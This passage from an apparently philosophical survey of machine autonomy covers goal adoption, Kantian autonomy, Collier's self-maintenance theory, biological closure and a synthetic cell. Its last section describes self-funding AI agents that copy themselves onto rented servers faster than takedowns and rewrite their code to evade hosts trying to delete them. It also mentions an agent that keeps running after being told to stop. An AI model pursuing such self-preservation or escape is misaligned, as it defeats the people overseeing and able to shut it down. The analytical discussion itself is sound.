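| Learned | She took up running to lose weight and now runs for its own sake | A program rewarded for points in a game comes to seek out whatever earns them |
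| Adopted from someone else | She helps a friend move because he wants to move | A personal agent looks for apartments because its user asked |
| Discovered by reasoning | She decides to save money so that she can travel | A coding agent decides to write a test so that it can find a bug |

People who say that AI agents now "set their own goals" often mean executive autonomy, the kind in the last row. A coding agent sets itself dozens of small goals in an hour, but each one is a means to something the developer asked for. Its autonomy is executive even if the developer never thought of any of the steps.

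Adoption allows an autonomous agent to serve someone else. In Castelfranchi's definition, one agent adopts another's goal if it comes to have the goal just because it believes that the other has it. A waiter brings soup because a customer wants soup, and if she changes her mind, he no longer has a reason to bring it. His own motive for taking on her goal may be his wages, kindness, or a larger aim that they share. Castelfranchi treats orders the same way, since a person can disobey an order and needs some motive to obey it. A system does not choose in this way whether to take on a goal that someone writes into it.

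A personal agent that watches apartment listings seems to fit the pattern. It takes on the goal when the user asks, drops it when she removes the task, and may refuse some requests. One could say that training gave it a general tendency to help its user, and that it takes on particular goals because they serve that tendency. But the tendency came from its developers, so the same question arises about whose goal that is. The waiter also did not choose the hunger that makes him need wages.

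### "People gave it its mission"

Many writers, including three quoted by Etzioni and Etzioni, conclude that no machine has goals of its own. George Lucas, a military ethicist, grants that the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Patriot missile are autonomous in the sense that they carry out their missions and adapt to unforeseen circumstances with little oversight, but he says neither can change or abort its mission on moral grounds. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos says a robot with the goal "make a good dinner" may cook a steak, a bouillabaisse or a dish of its own invention, but it can no more decide to murder its owner than a car can decide to fly away. The technologist Brad Templeton says a robot will be truly autonomous when it is told to go to work and goes to the beach instead.

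The argument behind these remarks is roughly that goal autonomy requires a system to have its own goals, and that a goal someone else gave it is not its own. People gave every machine its goals, so on this argument no machine has goal autonomy.

The three remarks support different conclusions, however. Lucas requires a capacity for moral objection, but something could have its own goals without having morals. Templeton's test is disobedience, but a robot that ended up at the beach because of an error in its map would not be autonomous. The test has to be that it went because it preferred the beach, and even then its manufacturer might have installed the preference. Autonomy also doesn't require disobedience, since a person who goes to work every morning because she likes her job is no less autonomous for it.

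Domingos's remark is about machines' goals, and it is less reassuring about how machines pursue them. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, point out that a caregiver robot could put its owner's cat in the microwave to prepare dinner. The robot would be pursuing exactly the goal somebody gave it. A machine can do a lot of harm with executive autonomy alone, so even a successful argument that machines lack goal autonomy is little evidence of how dangerous they are.

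### Humans get their aims from outside too

The argument's weak point is its assumption that a goal cannot be one's own if it came from someone else. Nobody chooses to feel hunger, and parents, teachers and neighbors supply many of a person's other aims. Etzioni and Etzioni write in the same article that people first acquire moral values from those who raise them, then modify these values as they meet new groups, and gradually develop a personal mix. The philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, whom Noema's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* quotes, called the idea of autonomy without any outside influence a "philosophical fantasy" and thought of autonomy as an ongoing process.

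If getting goals from outside ruled out goal autonomy, humans would not have it either. Anyone who claims that people have it and machines do not must therefore point to a difference in how they acquire their goals or can revise them.

One possible source of a machine's goals and rules is its individual history. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) call an agent's autonomy authentic if its actions stem from what it has experienced and learned as an individual. They contrast this with being self-driven, which only requires that the agent can keep going without human feedback. A robotic laboratory that designs and runs its own experiments for weeks is self-driven. A cat is authentic, since it can be up to the cat whether it scratches the couch, though not whether it sheds hair. A single-celled organism keeps itself alive, but how it reacts to light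 depends on the kind of organism it is rather than on its own experience.

In Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's model, an agent's past has to influence both its actions and its goals. A robot vacuum that has mapped its owner's apartment meets half of this requirement, because its past influences its route but not its goal. In 2024, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that the language models of the time were not agents, but thought that adding a memory of past events and tools for acting on the world might make them agents.

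History is a better test than origin, but it can fail when someone else has arranged that history. A person who grew up in a cult has aims that come from her own experience, yet many people would hesitate to call them hers. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil exclude "external manipulative or distorting influences", which rules out the cult member's aims but makes a language model hard to classify. Its developers deliberately shaped its experience to produce certain aims, which some people would call manipulation and others upbringing.

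The other possible criterion for autonomy is whether an agent can revise its goals. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Yamada, 2025) distinguishes weak autonomy, the ability to choose means to given goals, from strong autonomy, the ability to set and revise one's own goals and values. In Yamada's design, a strongly autonomous system has an additional function that lets it restructure how it evaluates its options. A woman who grew up in a cult and later rejects its teachings has used the ability to revise her values. On this view, it does not matter who supplied an agent's first aims, as long as the agent can revise them.

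A system needs some standard for revising its goals. If it changes them at random, they are no more its own than before, and if it follows a rule its programmers wrote, the programmers still control the result indirectly. People face a similar regress, since they judge their old values by other values they also picked up somewhere. Neither people nor machines have to revise everything at once, so the regress may be harmless for both, but it does mean that the ability to revise goals comes in degrees.

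### What a machine would need

The philosopher Michael Wheeler gives the most detailed list of conditions in *Autonomy* (2020), a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*. He starts from control, and borrows Daniel Dennett's point that an agent can be in control without controlling everything that affects it. A good soccer player, for example, can use a strong wind to curve a free kick into the goal. Similarly, an agent's aims don't need to be free of all outside influence, as long as the agent can do something with that influence.

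Wheeler builds on three aspects of control that the philosopher Margaret Boden described in 1996: how far an agent's own experience shapes the mechanisms that direct its behavior, how far those mechanisms are self-generated rather than imposed by a designer, and how far the agent can reflect on them and change them. Together, these aspects serve as coordinates that locate an agent in what Wheeler calls "autonomy space".

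Craig Reynolds's well-known computer simulation of flocking birds is an example of self-generation in a machine. He gave each virtual bird three rules: don't get too close to nearby birds, don't get too far away from them, and match their speed. The birds formed flocks that stayed together while moving around obstacles, although no rule mentioned a flock. Wheeler adds that self-organization cannot be sufficient for autonomy, since some chemical reactions and slime molds show it too.

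He also thinks that Boden's three conditions fall short of full autonomy. By full autonomy he means the kind that a superintelligent machine would need in order to pursue goals that diverge radically from human ones. It would have to arrive at its own life-plan and adapt this plan in light of experience and evidence. That leads straight back to the question of what makes a plan the agent's own. Wheeler says that an answer would require a theory of the self, and perhaps of consciousness. (Another approach, which John Collier develops, grounds a system's aims in its need to keep itself in existence.)

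Wheeler then replaces this question with one he considers less daunting. He asks whether a machine could respond to evidence by adding new "pro-attitudes" to the set that governs its behavior. Philosophers use this term for the desires, values and approving beliefs that guide a person's life. Fay Niker and colleagues argue that the human brain adds new pro-attitudes by Bayesian inference, a standard method for updating probabilities. AI researchers have long used Bayesian methods, so Wheeler sees no barrier in principle to a machine doing the same.

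For example, suppose a household robot initially assigns a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, to the claim that quiet in the evening is worth protecting. Then a resident complains about noise. If such a complaint is three times as likely when quiet matters as when it doesn't, the odds become 3 to 4 and the probability rises to about 0.43. After a second, independent complaint, the odds are 9 to 4 and the probability is about 0.69, so the robot moves its vacuuming from the evening to the morning.

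The robot has changed what it cares about in response to evidence, without being told to. But complaints count as evidence about what matters only because of the number three, and somebody had to choose that number or a procedure for learning it. A robot with a different number would have learned to ignore the complaints. Bayesian inference explains how a system gets from old attitudes to new ones, but not why the starting point belongs to the system. Humans also get their starting point from outside, through evolution and upbringing, so Wheeler's substitute question is probably fair to ask of machines, though it probably leaves the original question about ownership unanswered.

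### Rules that everyone could follow

A system that chooses its own goals but takes its rules from someone else is only partly self-governing. Castelfranchi and Falcone's *Founding Autonomy* (2004) therefore lists autonomy about norms separately from autonomy about goals. The most influential theory of self-made rules is Kant's. Hooker and Kim apply it to machines and conclude that a truly autonomous machine cannot act unethically.

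They object to Franklin and Graesser's "own agenda" and to a similar definition by Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno, in which autonomous agents generate goals from within instead of adopting them from others. These definitions, they argue, confuse autonomy with independence. If a child says that 2 + 2 = 5 and defends this as his autonomous choice, he has misunderstood autonomy, because an autonomous choice needs a rational basis. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

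1. An action is autonomous if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are nothing more than conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent.
4. Therefore, no autonomous action is unethical.

An action, unlike mere behavior, must be explained by reasons. Everything an agent does has physical causes, but some of it can also be explained by reasons. A mosquito doesn't deliberate before it bites, so its bite has only physical causes. A hiccup also has only physical causes, but holding one's breath to stop the hiccups can be explained by reasons too, since the person may have heard that it works and decided to try it. The reasons needn't be good, but they must be coherent enough to explain the action.

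Hooker and Kim bring in ethics through the idea that a reason's validity does not depend on who has it. If convenience justifies my lying, it justifies anyone's lying whenever it is convenient. But if everyone did that, nobody would believe the lies and lying would no longer be convenient, so the reason defeats itself. Hooker and Kim call this test the generalization principle. It does not forbid all lies. The office workers in Amsterdam who told the police they did not know where Anne Frank's family was hiding had a reason that passes the test. Even if everyone in their position had lied and the police had believed none of them, the lie would still have kept the police from learning the location.

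A second principle protects other agents' plans. A robot may pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car she has not seen, because she planned to cross if no car was coming. It must not lock someone in a closet to stop him from cheating on his taxes, since that would also prevent him from doing many ethical things.

For a machine, the test applies to if-then rules, where the "if" part states the reason. Hooker and Kim's example is a self-driving ambulance that uses its siren to save time when there is no emergency. Its programmers could disguise this by writing a separate rule for each route and hour of the day. Each rule would pass the test because it would apply so rarely that drivers would still get out of the way. But the real reason in every case is to get there faster, and if all ambulances used their sirens for that reason, drivers would learn to ignore them.

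The test cannot be applied to many current systems. Hooker and Kim regard the output of a robot's neural network as a cause of its actions, not a reason for them. To be autonomous, the robot would have to produce reasons for its actions and check whether those reasons could hold for everyone. Hooker and Kim do not claim that anyone can or should build such a machine.

The premise that connects ethics with coherence is the most doubtful. If someone lies to get out of a dinner invitation because she wants to stay home, her reason may fail the generalization test, but it still explains what she did. If Hooker and Kim were right, her lie would no more be an action than a hiccup is. This is hard to accept, since they allow that a man acts for a reason, though an irrational one, when he avoids a perfectly safe bridge because he once had an accident there.

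Someone can also act cruelly for coherent reasons. Suppose a man kicks stray dogs because he dislikes them. If everyone who disliked dogs did the same, it would not hinder his purpose. The principle about other agents' plans does not clearly protect the dogs either, since it is doubtful that dogs have plans based on reasons in the sense Hooker and Kim require. Hooker and Kim say further principles follow from the same kind of reasoning, and perhaps one of them covers this case, but the two they work out don't seem to.

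### Whether the conclusion reassures

Hooker and Kim offer their conclusion as a way for people to protect themselves from intelligent machines, but if it holds, it holds because of how they define autonomy. A weapon that ignored an order to return and destroyed a village would not be a counterexample, because it acted unethically and so was only independent, not autonomous in their sense. That distinction would not protect the villagers. The conclusion describes a goal for engineers and does not predict how a machine will behave once people lose control of it.

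Hooker and Kim say that a machine can be independent without being autonomous, and they recommend that laws and standards ensure that independent machines are also autonomous. Checking this would be difficult, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost anything, and the reason it gives may have had nothing to do with what it did. Under their distinction, an inspector would have to establish that the stated reason really explains the action, but Hooker and Kim do not describe how.

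Good behavior doesn't require autonomy of this kind either. Hooker and Kim accept that engineers can apply ethical principles when designing machines that have no reasons of their own. Gomila and Amengual (2012), in *Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents*, similarly distinguish between keeping a machine's behavior within permissible limits and giving it the abilities it needs to take part in moral life. They count only the second as full autonomy and argue that it requires a motivational component. Hooker and Kim require only the formal ability to act on coherent reasons, not feelings. A machine could presumably work out that a lie fails the generalization test and still lie. Gomila and Amengual's motivational requirement at least addresses what would stop it.

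The Kantian view would also restrict what people may do, because the principle about other agents' plans would protect any machine that became autonomous in this sense. Its owner could not interfere with its ethical plans, for instance by reprogramming it, just because they had become inconvenient. Etzioni and Etzioni see no objection to reprogramming a car that causes harm, and Hooker and Kim could agree, because they allow people to prevent unethical behavior. But a robot that had done nothing wrong would have a claim to be left alone, which no one attributes to ordinary machines.

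Wheeler ends his chapter with the related but more tentative idea that a self-driving car or a weapon might be safer if it could reflect on how its actions affect sentient beings, and safer still if it could form and revise a life-plan. Full autonomy, which people fear, might then help with the problems of the limited autonomy machines already have. He concedes that this depends on the machine's plan reflecting real understanding of people and empathy for them, but his conditions don't guarantee that it will.

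### Who retains authority

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls an agent autonomous if nobody retains authority over how it pursues its goals, wherever those goals came from. The agent may have generated them itself, been built with them, or received them from a person who then gave up all authority over them. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. Ferreira works for a company, Wyrde AI.

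The definition depends on what Ferreira calls a mandate, a record of what an agent may do on someone's behalf. That person creates the record and can revoke it. An agent is delegated while it has a mandate in force and autonomous otherwise.

This theory classifies some familiar systems differently. A self-driving car is delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, even if she sleeps the whole way. A coding agent working on a developer's task is also delegated. Ferreira's example of an autonomous agent is a program that plays games against itself. Oren Etzioni denied that AlphaGo was autonomous because it could not decide to play a different game, but Ferreira considers only whether anyone holds a mandate over the program's play. A thermostat is not an agent in this theory, because it weighs nothing up before it acts, but the temperature set on its dial still counts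 as a minimal mandate.

Owning an agent is separate from holding the mandate over it. A company may run the servers that an agent needs, and be able to shut it down, while a customer holds the mandate. An autonomous agent can also have an owner who is able to shut it down. If no one has a mandate over an agent, Ferreira holds its owner responsible for it.

The proposal works well for humans, even though they get their aims from outside. An adult may have all her values from her parents, but they no longer have authority over how she lives by them. At work, she resembles a delegated agent because her employer can change or cancel her assignments. The definition is also easier to apply than most of the others, because a lawyer or an auditor can look for a mandate without a theory of the self.

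The weakness of Ferreira's definition is that it depends on authority, and having authority over an agent is different from being able to control it. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to stop, and it continues. While her mandate is in force, the agent is delegated, though it has broken the terms of its delegation. If she then revokes the mandate and the agent still continues, it becomes autonomous by Ferreira's definition. Her attempt to regain control has changed the agent's status, although the agent itself has not changed. At that point she needs someone who can switch it off. Ferreira recommends that every agent, delegated or autonomous, have an identifiable owner who can do so.

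## Collier's account of systems that govern and maintain themselves

The philosopher John Collier defines autonomy by what keeps a system in existence. In *What is Autonomy?* (2002), he counts a system as autonomous if it uses its own information to change itself and its surroundings in ways that make it more likely to survive. Under the stricter definition in his project description from the same year, *Autonomy: A Dynamical Account*, a system is autonomous if and only if the organization of its internal processes is "the dominant factor in the system's self-preservation".

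The definition does not mention operators, and it suggests how a system could have a goal that nobody gave it. A taxi that never reaches its passenger's destination is still the same taxi, but a bacterium that can't take in food eventually falls apart. Survival is at stake for the bacterium whether or not anyone wants it to survive. Collier therefore treats autonomy as the foundation of function, meaning, and intentionality (the capacity of a thought or signal to be about something).

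### Unity, cohesion and work

A system can maintain itself only if there is a "self" to maintain, so Collier starts with unity, the relation that connects the parts of a thing to one another and to nothing else. For physical things, he calls this relation cohesion, the causal connections among a thing's parts that let the whole resist disturbances.

Collier illustrates cohesion with a quartz crystal and gas in a box. Bonds between the crystal's atoms hold it together, so pushing one end moves all of it. Gas molecules hardly attract one another and stay together only because the walls keep them in, so the gas disperses if someone opens the box. The gas has no cohesion of its own, although the closed box does.

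Cohesion makes a crystal an individual thing, but not an autonomous one, because the crystal does nothing to preserve itself. Collier calls this the passive independence of rocks and planets, and contrasts it with the active independence of organisms and intellects. An organism's parts constantly wear out, so it has to use energy to repair and replace them. In Collier's account, autonomy is cohesion that a system maintains by doing work.

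By this standard, an armed land mine is more like the crystal than the bacterium, because it lasts for decades only thanks to its tough case. A wound-up clock does work, but that work moves its hands and does not help preserve the clock.

### What the definition requires

Collier's statements of the view combine several requirements. This table separates them, with a bacterium as the example.

| Requirement | Meaning | In a bacterium |
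|---|---|---|
| Independence | The system is a whole, distinct from its surroundings | A membrane encloses it |
| Openness | Matter, energy and information cross its boundary | It takes in sugar and expels waste |
| Self-produced governance | The system makes whatever directs its processes | It copies its genes and builds the proteins that switch them on and off |
| Self-maintenance | The system uses this governance to preserve itself | Its genes direct the repair of its membrane |
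| Sensitivity | It responds to internal as well as external stimuli | It reacts to a shortage of amino acids inside and to food outside |
| Flexible functions | It can change its basic functions to become more viable | It starts making enzymes for another sugar when its usual one runs out |
| Self-organization within limits | It can deal with the unexpected without losing its autonomy | Its chemistry settles into a new balance after a sudden change in temperature |

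Many machines meet some of these requirements. A coding agent that saves notes and later follows them uses its own information to modify what it does, but it does so to fix the developer's bug rather than to preserve itself.

Fixing bugs has some influence on whether an agent keeps running, because customers keep paying for useful agents. One could therefore argue that fixing bugs is the agent's way of staying in existence. But the developer's subscription, the company's plans and the staff who maintain the servers have much more influence, and the word "dominant" is meant to exclude cases like this.

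### Autopoiesis and closure to efficient cause

Collier credits two earlier theories with taking autonomy seriously when most of biology and cognitive science neglected it. Both rely on closure, meaning that a system's processes depend on and sustain one another.

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called their version autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-production". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce its components, and those components regenerate the network and form its boundary. In a living cell, for example, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to react, so each depends on the other.

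The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen used Aristotle's distinction between a material cause, which is what a thing is made from, and an efficient cause, which is what makes it. Flour is a material cause of bread, and the baker is an efficient cause. In a cell, enzymes are the bakers. But enzymes break down, so something must make new ones, and something else must make whatever makes them. Rosen's model shows how this regress can end:

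- f turns raw materials A into products B (metabolism)
- Φ uses B to make new f (repair)
- β uses f to make new Φ (replication)

Something still has to make β, and Rosen showed that, under certain mathematical conditions, the products B can determine it themselves. The system then produces all of its own makers and takes only raw materials from outside. Rosen called such a system closed to efficient causation, and argued that organisms, unlike machines, are closed in this way.

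In both theories, a system is either closed or not. Collier objects that they also make autonomous systems closed to information. An agent has to interact with the world, and a bacterium that swims toward sugar is using information from outside. Maturana and Varela could reply that, in their theory, the environment can trigger changes in an organism, although the organism's structure determines what those changes are. Whether that counts as receiving information depends partly on how "information" is defined.

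The dispute continues. Raginsky (2023), in *Biological Autonomy*, proposes to avoid it with an approach from the control theorist Jan Willems, which does not label anything as an input or an output beforehand. Willems describes a system by the set of histories that it allows. If two systems are connected, the only histories left are those that both allow:

joint behavior = (what the system allows) ∩ (what its surroundings allow)

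A chilly room, for example, allows a history in which it stays at 15 degrees all night with the heater off. A thermostat set to 20 degrees does not, so the two together rule that history out. In this sense, a system and its surroundings control each other, and one can describe this control without first deciding whether the system is open or closed.

### Partial closure

Collier keeps the idea of closure but allows it to be partial. Some of the processes that preserve a system can form loops inside it while others run through its surroundings. The system's degree of autonomy depends on how organized it is compared with its interactions with the environment.

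Some bacteria that live inside animal cells have lost the genes for making many amino acids and take them from their host. Under an all-or-nothing theory, such a bacterium must count as either closed or not closed. Collier can say that it is somewhat less autonomous than a free-living relative, which seems more sensible.

A system can become less able to maintain itself, though, without becoming less able to govern itself. A patient on dialysis depends on a machine to do work her kidneys used to do, so her body is less autonomous than before in Collier's sense, but she does not necessarily have less control over her life. Collier could answer that he counts intellects as well as organisms as independent systems, and that her intellect is as autonomous as ever. But he would then have to explain what it means for an intellect to preserve itself, which is much less clear than what it means for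 a cell.

### Logical depth as a yardstick

Collier proposes to measure organization by logical depth, a concept from the physicist Charles Bennett. In simplified form:

depth of x = running time of the shortest program that outputs x

Here x is a complete description of the object. (Bennett also allows programs slightly longer than the shortest, so that a trivial difference in length does not change the result.)

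A crystal has little logical depth because a short program can place one group of atoms, repeat the pattern and finish quickly. A gas is also shallow. The positions of its molecules have no pattern, so the program has to contain the whole list of positions and only has to print it. An organism should be much deeper, because much of its structure follows from a fairly compact starting point, including its genes, but only through a very long series of steps. Simple measures of order put crystals and gases at opposite ends of the scale, while logical depth puts both near the bottom, as Collier's account requires.

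Collier admits that logical depth is often impossible to compute. Showing that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, including those still running with no sign of stopping. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop. Logical depth may explain what it means for one system to be more organized than another, but it does not provide a way to measure how organized a bacterium or a driverless taxi is.

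Even a computable version of depth would have to be restricted. Suppose a supercomputer runs for a year on a problem that has no shortcut. A printout of the result is very deep, but it does nothing to preserve itself. (Some information-theoretic measures of self-determination have a similar problem with memory cards.) Depth might measure autonomy, but only if one applied it solely to the processes that keep a system going and compared the internal ones with the external ones.

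### Gas leaks and panic attacks

A theory based on self-preservation may include things that merely happen to persist. The philosopher Justin Garson made this objection in 2017 to theories that explain biological function by self-maintenance. Rider describes two of Garson's counterexamples in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*.

Two examples raise a problem for the view that a trait's function is whatever helps it persist. The first is a gas leak in a laboratory that knocks out any scientist who comes to seal it. The leak helps to keep itself going, but nobody would say that it has the function of preserving itself. The second is panic disorder, in which each attack makes the person more nervous and so makes further attacks more likely. The view implies that panic attacks have a function, although they seem to be a clear case of something going wrong.

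Garson was objecting to theories of function, but the objection also applies to Collier, who calls processes functional if they contribute to a system's autonomy. Collier has a good answer about the gas leak. It lasts mainly because of a crack in a pipe and the pressure behind it, and the gas produces neither by knocking people out, so the leak's internal organization is not the dominant factor. The same would be true of a machine that could preserve itself only by stopping people from switching it off. It might last longer, but it would still depend on others for electricity and repairs.

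The panic attack example requires a further distinction between a cycle and closure, which Rider takes from Matteo Mossio and his colleagues. In a cycle, effects lead back to their own causes, while in closure the system also helps produce the conditions that make the loop possible. Mossio and Alvaro Moreno illustrate a mere cycle with billiard balls that bounce off one another forever on a frictionless table. The motion sustains itself but does not make or repair the balls. A panic attack is likewise only a cycle, because it depends on nerves, glands and a heart that the rest of the body maintains.

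Rider does not want the theory to depend on answers like these, because every added condition exposes it to new counterexamples. He recommends treating closure as a scientific model instead of a definition. According to the biologist Richard Levins, no model can maximize generality, realism and precision at once. A very general model will fit some odd cases, and Rider thinks researchers should judge it by whether it helps them. For example, Maël Montévil and Ana Soto used the theory to model how breast tissue takes shape, with five interacting layers of constraints. Researchers can add or remove constraints in such a model to see what each contributes.

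Rider defends closure well as a tool for biologists. The defense does not help someone decide whether a particular machine is autonomous, because that requires a definition that distinguishes autonomous systems from others, and Rider gives up such a definition in defending closure.

### Moreno and Mossio's later theory

Moreno and Mossio's 2015 book, also called *Biological Autonomy*, is more specific than Collier about what has to be closed. They distinguish processes from constraints. A constraint directs a process while staying roughly the same itself, as blood vessels do when they direct the flow of blood. A set of constraints is closed if each one depends on at least one other in the set, and at least one other depends on it. For example, the heart pumps blood to the lungs, and the lungs supply the oxygen that the heart muscle needs. An organism whose constraints are closed can still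 exchange energy and matter with its surroundings.

The test is easier to apply than Collier's, because one can check what makes and repairs each part that directs a process. It still depends on scale. Rider explains that a red blood cell is a constraint for a biologist who studies the chemistry inside it, but only part of the flow for one who studies circulation.

Moreno and Mossio also require a second layer of organization. Constitutive processes keep an organism going from moment to moment, while regulatory processes adjust them when conditions change. Digesting sugar is constitutive, and switching to another sugar when the usual one runs out is regulatory. This distinction also lets them explain malfunction. In panic disorder, the senses and nervous system, which are supposed to regulate the heart and adrenal glands, signal danger where there is none. The panic attack is dysfunctional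 by the standards of the whole organism, even if it sustains itself.

Collier treats autonomy as a matter of degree, whereas Moreno and Mossio use closure to distinguish organisms from simpler self-sustaining things such as a candle flame, which melts the wax that feeds it but does not make its wick. This distinction is not perfectly sharp, because Montévil and Mossio also describe a "tendency to closure" that can vary in degree. Ecologists have applied this idea to systems such as the small community of organisms living in a bromeliad.

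Collier's theory is also broader than Moreno and Mossio's. They count only living systems as autonomous, while he includes intellects and leaves more room for other kinds of system.

Purposes that don't serve survival are a problem for both. A lifeguard who drowns while saving a stranger acts on an aim of her own, and it would be strange to call the rescue a failure of autonomy. Defenders can argue that such acts ultimately serve some larger self-maintaining system, or accept that self-maintenance is not the only source of a system's own goals.

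### Whether origin or present organization decides

Collier accepts that some artifacts govern themselves, but his project description says that "the origin of their self-governance lies outside themselves". This seems to rule out autonomy for any machine, because somebody built it. The same reasoning would rule out a manufactured bacterium, whose self-governance would originate in a laboratory, but Collier holds that such a bacterium would be as autonomous as a natural one.

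The two claims conflict if "origin" means the historical beginning. But on that reading no natural bacterium would be autonomous either, because every one of them got its genes, its membrane and its first working parts from a parent cell. (People's goals raise a similar difficulty, since they also come from outside.)

"Origin" could instead mean whatever produces the governance now. A manufactured bacterium would copy its own genes and replace its own enzymes, so after a few generations hardly any of it would have been made by engineers. A thermostat never remakes the strip or the dial that governs it. On this reading, Collier's claims are consistent, and a system's present organization determines whether it is autonomous. Its history is still useful evidence, because most things that people build do not rebuild themselves.

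Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, take a similar position. They argue that a system is not strongly autonomous if a designer has fully specified its identity and it cannot regenerate its own constitution, however adaptive or lifelike its behavior. But they see no contradiction in artificial autonomy. The designer would create conditions in which an autonomous system can form itself, instead of specifying the finished system.

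### A manufactured cell

In July 2026, a team led by Kate Adamala and Aaron Engelhart at the University of Minnesota announced SpudCell, a synthetic cell that comes fairly close to Collier's example. According to the University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle*, the cell feeds, grows, copies its genome and divides. Its genome has about 90,000 base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, split across seven pieces. The researchers introduced a genetic change that made some cells grow faster, and after five generations the faster type had outcompeted the original.

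SpudCell cannot make ribosomes, the structures that build proteins. In *Did scientists just create synthetic life?*, Youmshajekian (2026) reports that the researchers take ribosomes from the bacterium *E. coli* and deliver them in tiny droplets, along with lipids and nutrients. The cells still falter after about five rounds of division.

Nobody is sure why. Michael Jewett, a bioengineer at Stanford who was not involved, suggests that the ribosomes may become too diluted. If a cell received no new ones and always divided them equally, each descendant would have 1/2⁵, or about 3 percent, of the original number after five divisions. Another possible cause is that the pieces of DNA do not always reach both daughter cells. After five rounds, only about 30 percent of the cells had a full copy of the genome.

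Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026) states that SpudCell is "not alive by any definition", because it needs constant deliveries of food and ribosomes to survive and has no good way to remove waste. Guenot's *Scientists just created the most lifelike cell ever made in a lab* (2026) reports that experts do not consider it "truly autonomous".

Collier's account explains why the ribosomes are a more serious problem than the food. Every organism takes in food, but only as raw material. Ribosomes do the building, which makes them efficient causes in Rosen's sense and constraints in Moreno and Mossio's. A cell that gets its ribosomes from outside depends on its environment for part of its own organization.

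SpudCell also supports the view that a system's autonomy depends on its present organization rather than on how it was made. Engelhart says future versions may include the genes for ribosomes, although getting a ribosome to assemble from scratch is its own research field. If a later version built its own ribosomes and divided indefinitely on food alone, the main reason for denying its autonomy would no longer apply, even though people had made it in the same laboratory.

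### The vacuum that recharges itself

Di Paolo and Iizuka complain that roboticists use "autonomous" loosely for machines that are mobile, adaptive or able to recharge themselves. A robot vacuum that returns to its dock does have a trace of autonomy in Collier's sense, because it detects that its own battery is low and changes its behavior in a way that keeps it running.

But recharging preserves only the battery's charge. The owner clears the brushes and eventually replaces the battery, and a power company supplies the electricity. The wheels carry the vacuum to the dock, and the charge from the dock turns the wheels, but neither makes or repairs the other. In Mossio's terms, this is a cycle, like the billiard balls, rather than closure.

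Di Paolo and Iizuka add that an autonomous system must be precarious, meaning that its component processes would run down without the organization that connects them. The vacuum's parts mostly don't depend on its activity. After six months in a closet with a flat battery, it will probably work again once someone charges it. A bacterium usually decays if its metabolism stops. Some bacteria can survive for years as dormant spores, but they have to build the spores themselves first.

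A manufacturer could equip the dock with a robotic arm to replace worn brushes and software to order new ones. Under Collier's account, that system would have slightly more autonomy, but a factory would still make the brushes, the arm and the dock. One could count the factory, and then its suppliers, as part of the system. A whole industry, including its human workers, might maintain itself, but that would not make any single vacuum autonomous.

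### Agents that pay for their own computing

Software has no brushes to wear out, but it stops if nobody pays for the computer it runs on. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can sustain its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, without ongoing human participation. Such an agent breaks even if its expected revenue over some period at least equals its costs:

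E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The costs come from running the model, using outside tools, renting computers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed attempts. Suppose these come to $3 a day, and the agent looks for work by sending emails, one in ten of which leads to an $8 job. Each email then brings in $0.80 on average, so the agent would need to send at least four a day to cover its costs.

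An agent that breaks even still depends on its host, who can shut it down however much money it has. Qu and colleagues therefore describe a further stage, in which the agent rents other computers and starts copies of itself there. The lineage of copies can persist if new copies appear faster than people take them down:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

For example, if the lineage gains three copies and loses two to takedowns each week, it grows by one copy a week, even though any single copy could be taken down. At the last stage, the agents also change their own strategies, tools and code when conditions change, much as Collier requires of an autonomous system.

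People have tried to build agents like this. Conway Research's *automaton*, which was online by February 2026, comes with the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." COAI Research says the program creates its own cryptocurrency wallet, earns money, modifies its own source code and, if it does well enough, starts "child" agents. In September 2026, Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, reported an email from an agent "about 12 days old" that was looking for freelance work to pay for its use of a language model. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*, Bronsdon (2026) describes reading Shevlin's posts, contacting an agent named Pip and paying it for an essay.

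These cases show that agents can seek and get paid work, but none documents an agent that covered all its costs for a long time. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues found only "limited evidence" that agents could be economically autonomous over extended periods.

Even an agent that covered its costs would not clearly be autonomous in Collier's sense, because other people would make and repair its servers, and usually train its language model. Conway's founder, for example, writes that he bought more servers to give the agents "more homes". Buying what one needs does not rule out autonomy, since most people buy their food, but a person's body turns the food into muscle and blood, while the agent pays others to keep its machinery working.

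The threat to the agent's existence is also partly artificial. A starving animal dies whatever anyone decides, but an agent that runs out of money stops because of a rule, and its host could waive that rule or give the agent free computing. If someone has kept the agent's files, they can restart it later, as an owner can recharge a vacuum.

The hardest case for Collier's definition would be an agent at Qu and colleagues' last stage whose hosts were trying to delete it. It might survive for years by earning money, moving between companies and rewriting its code whenever a host found a way to block it. People would still have built every server it used, but any program could use those servers, so they would not explain why this agent was still running when other programs had disappeared. Unlike the gas leak, the agent would also be securing the resources it ran on, and one could reasonably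 argue that its own organization had become the dominant factor in its survival. It would still fail Moreno and Mossio's stricter test, because it would not produce the hardware that its processes depend on.

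## How laws define an autonomous machine

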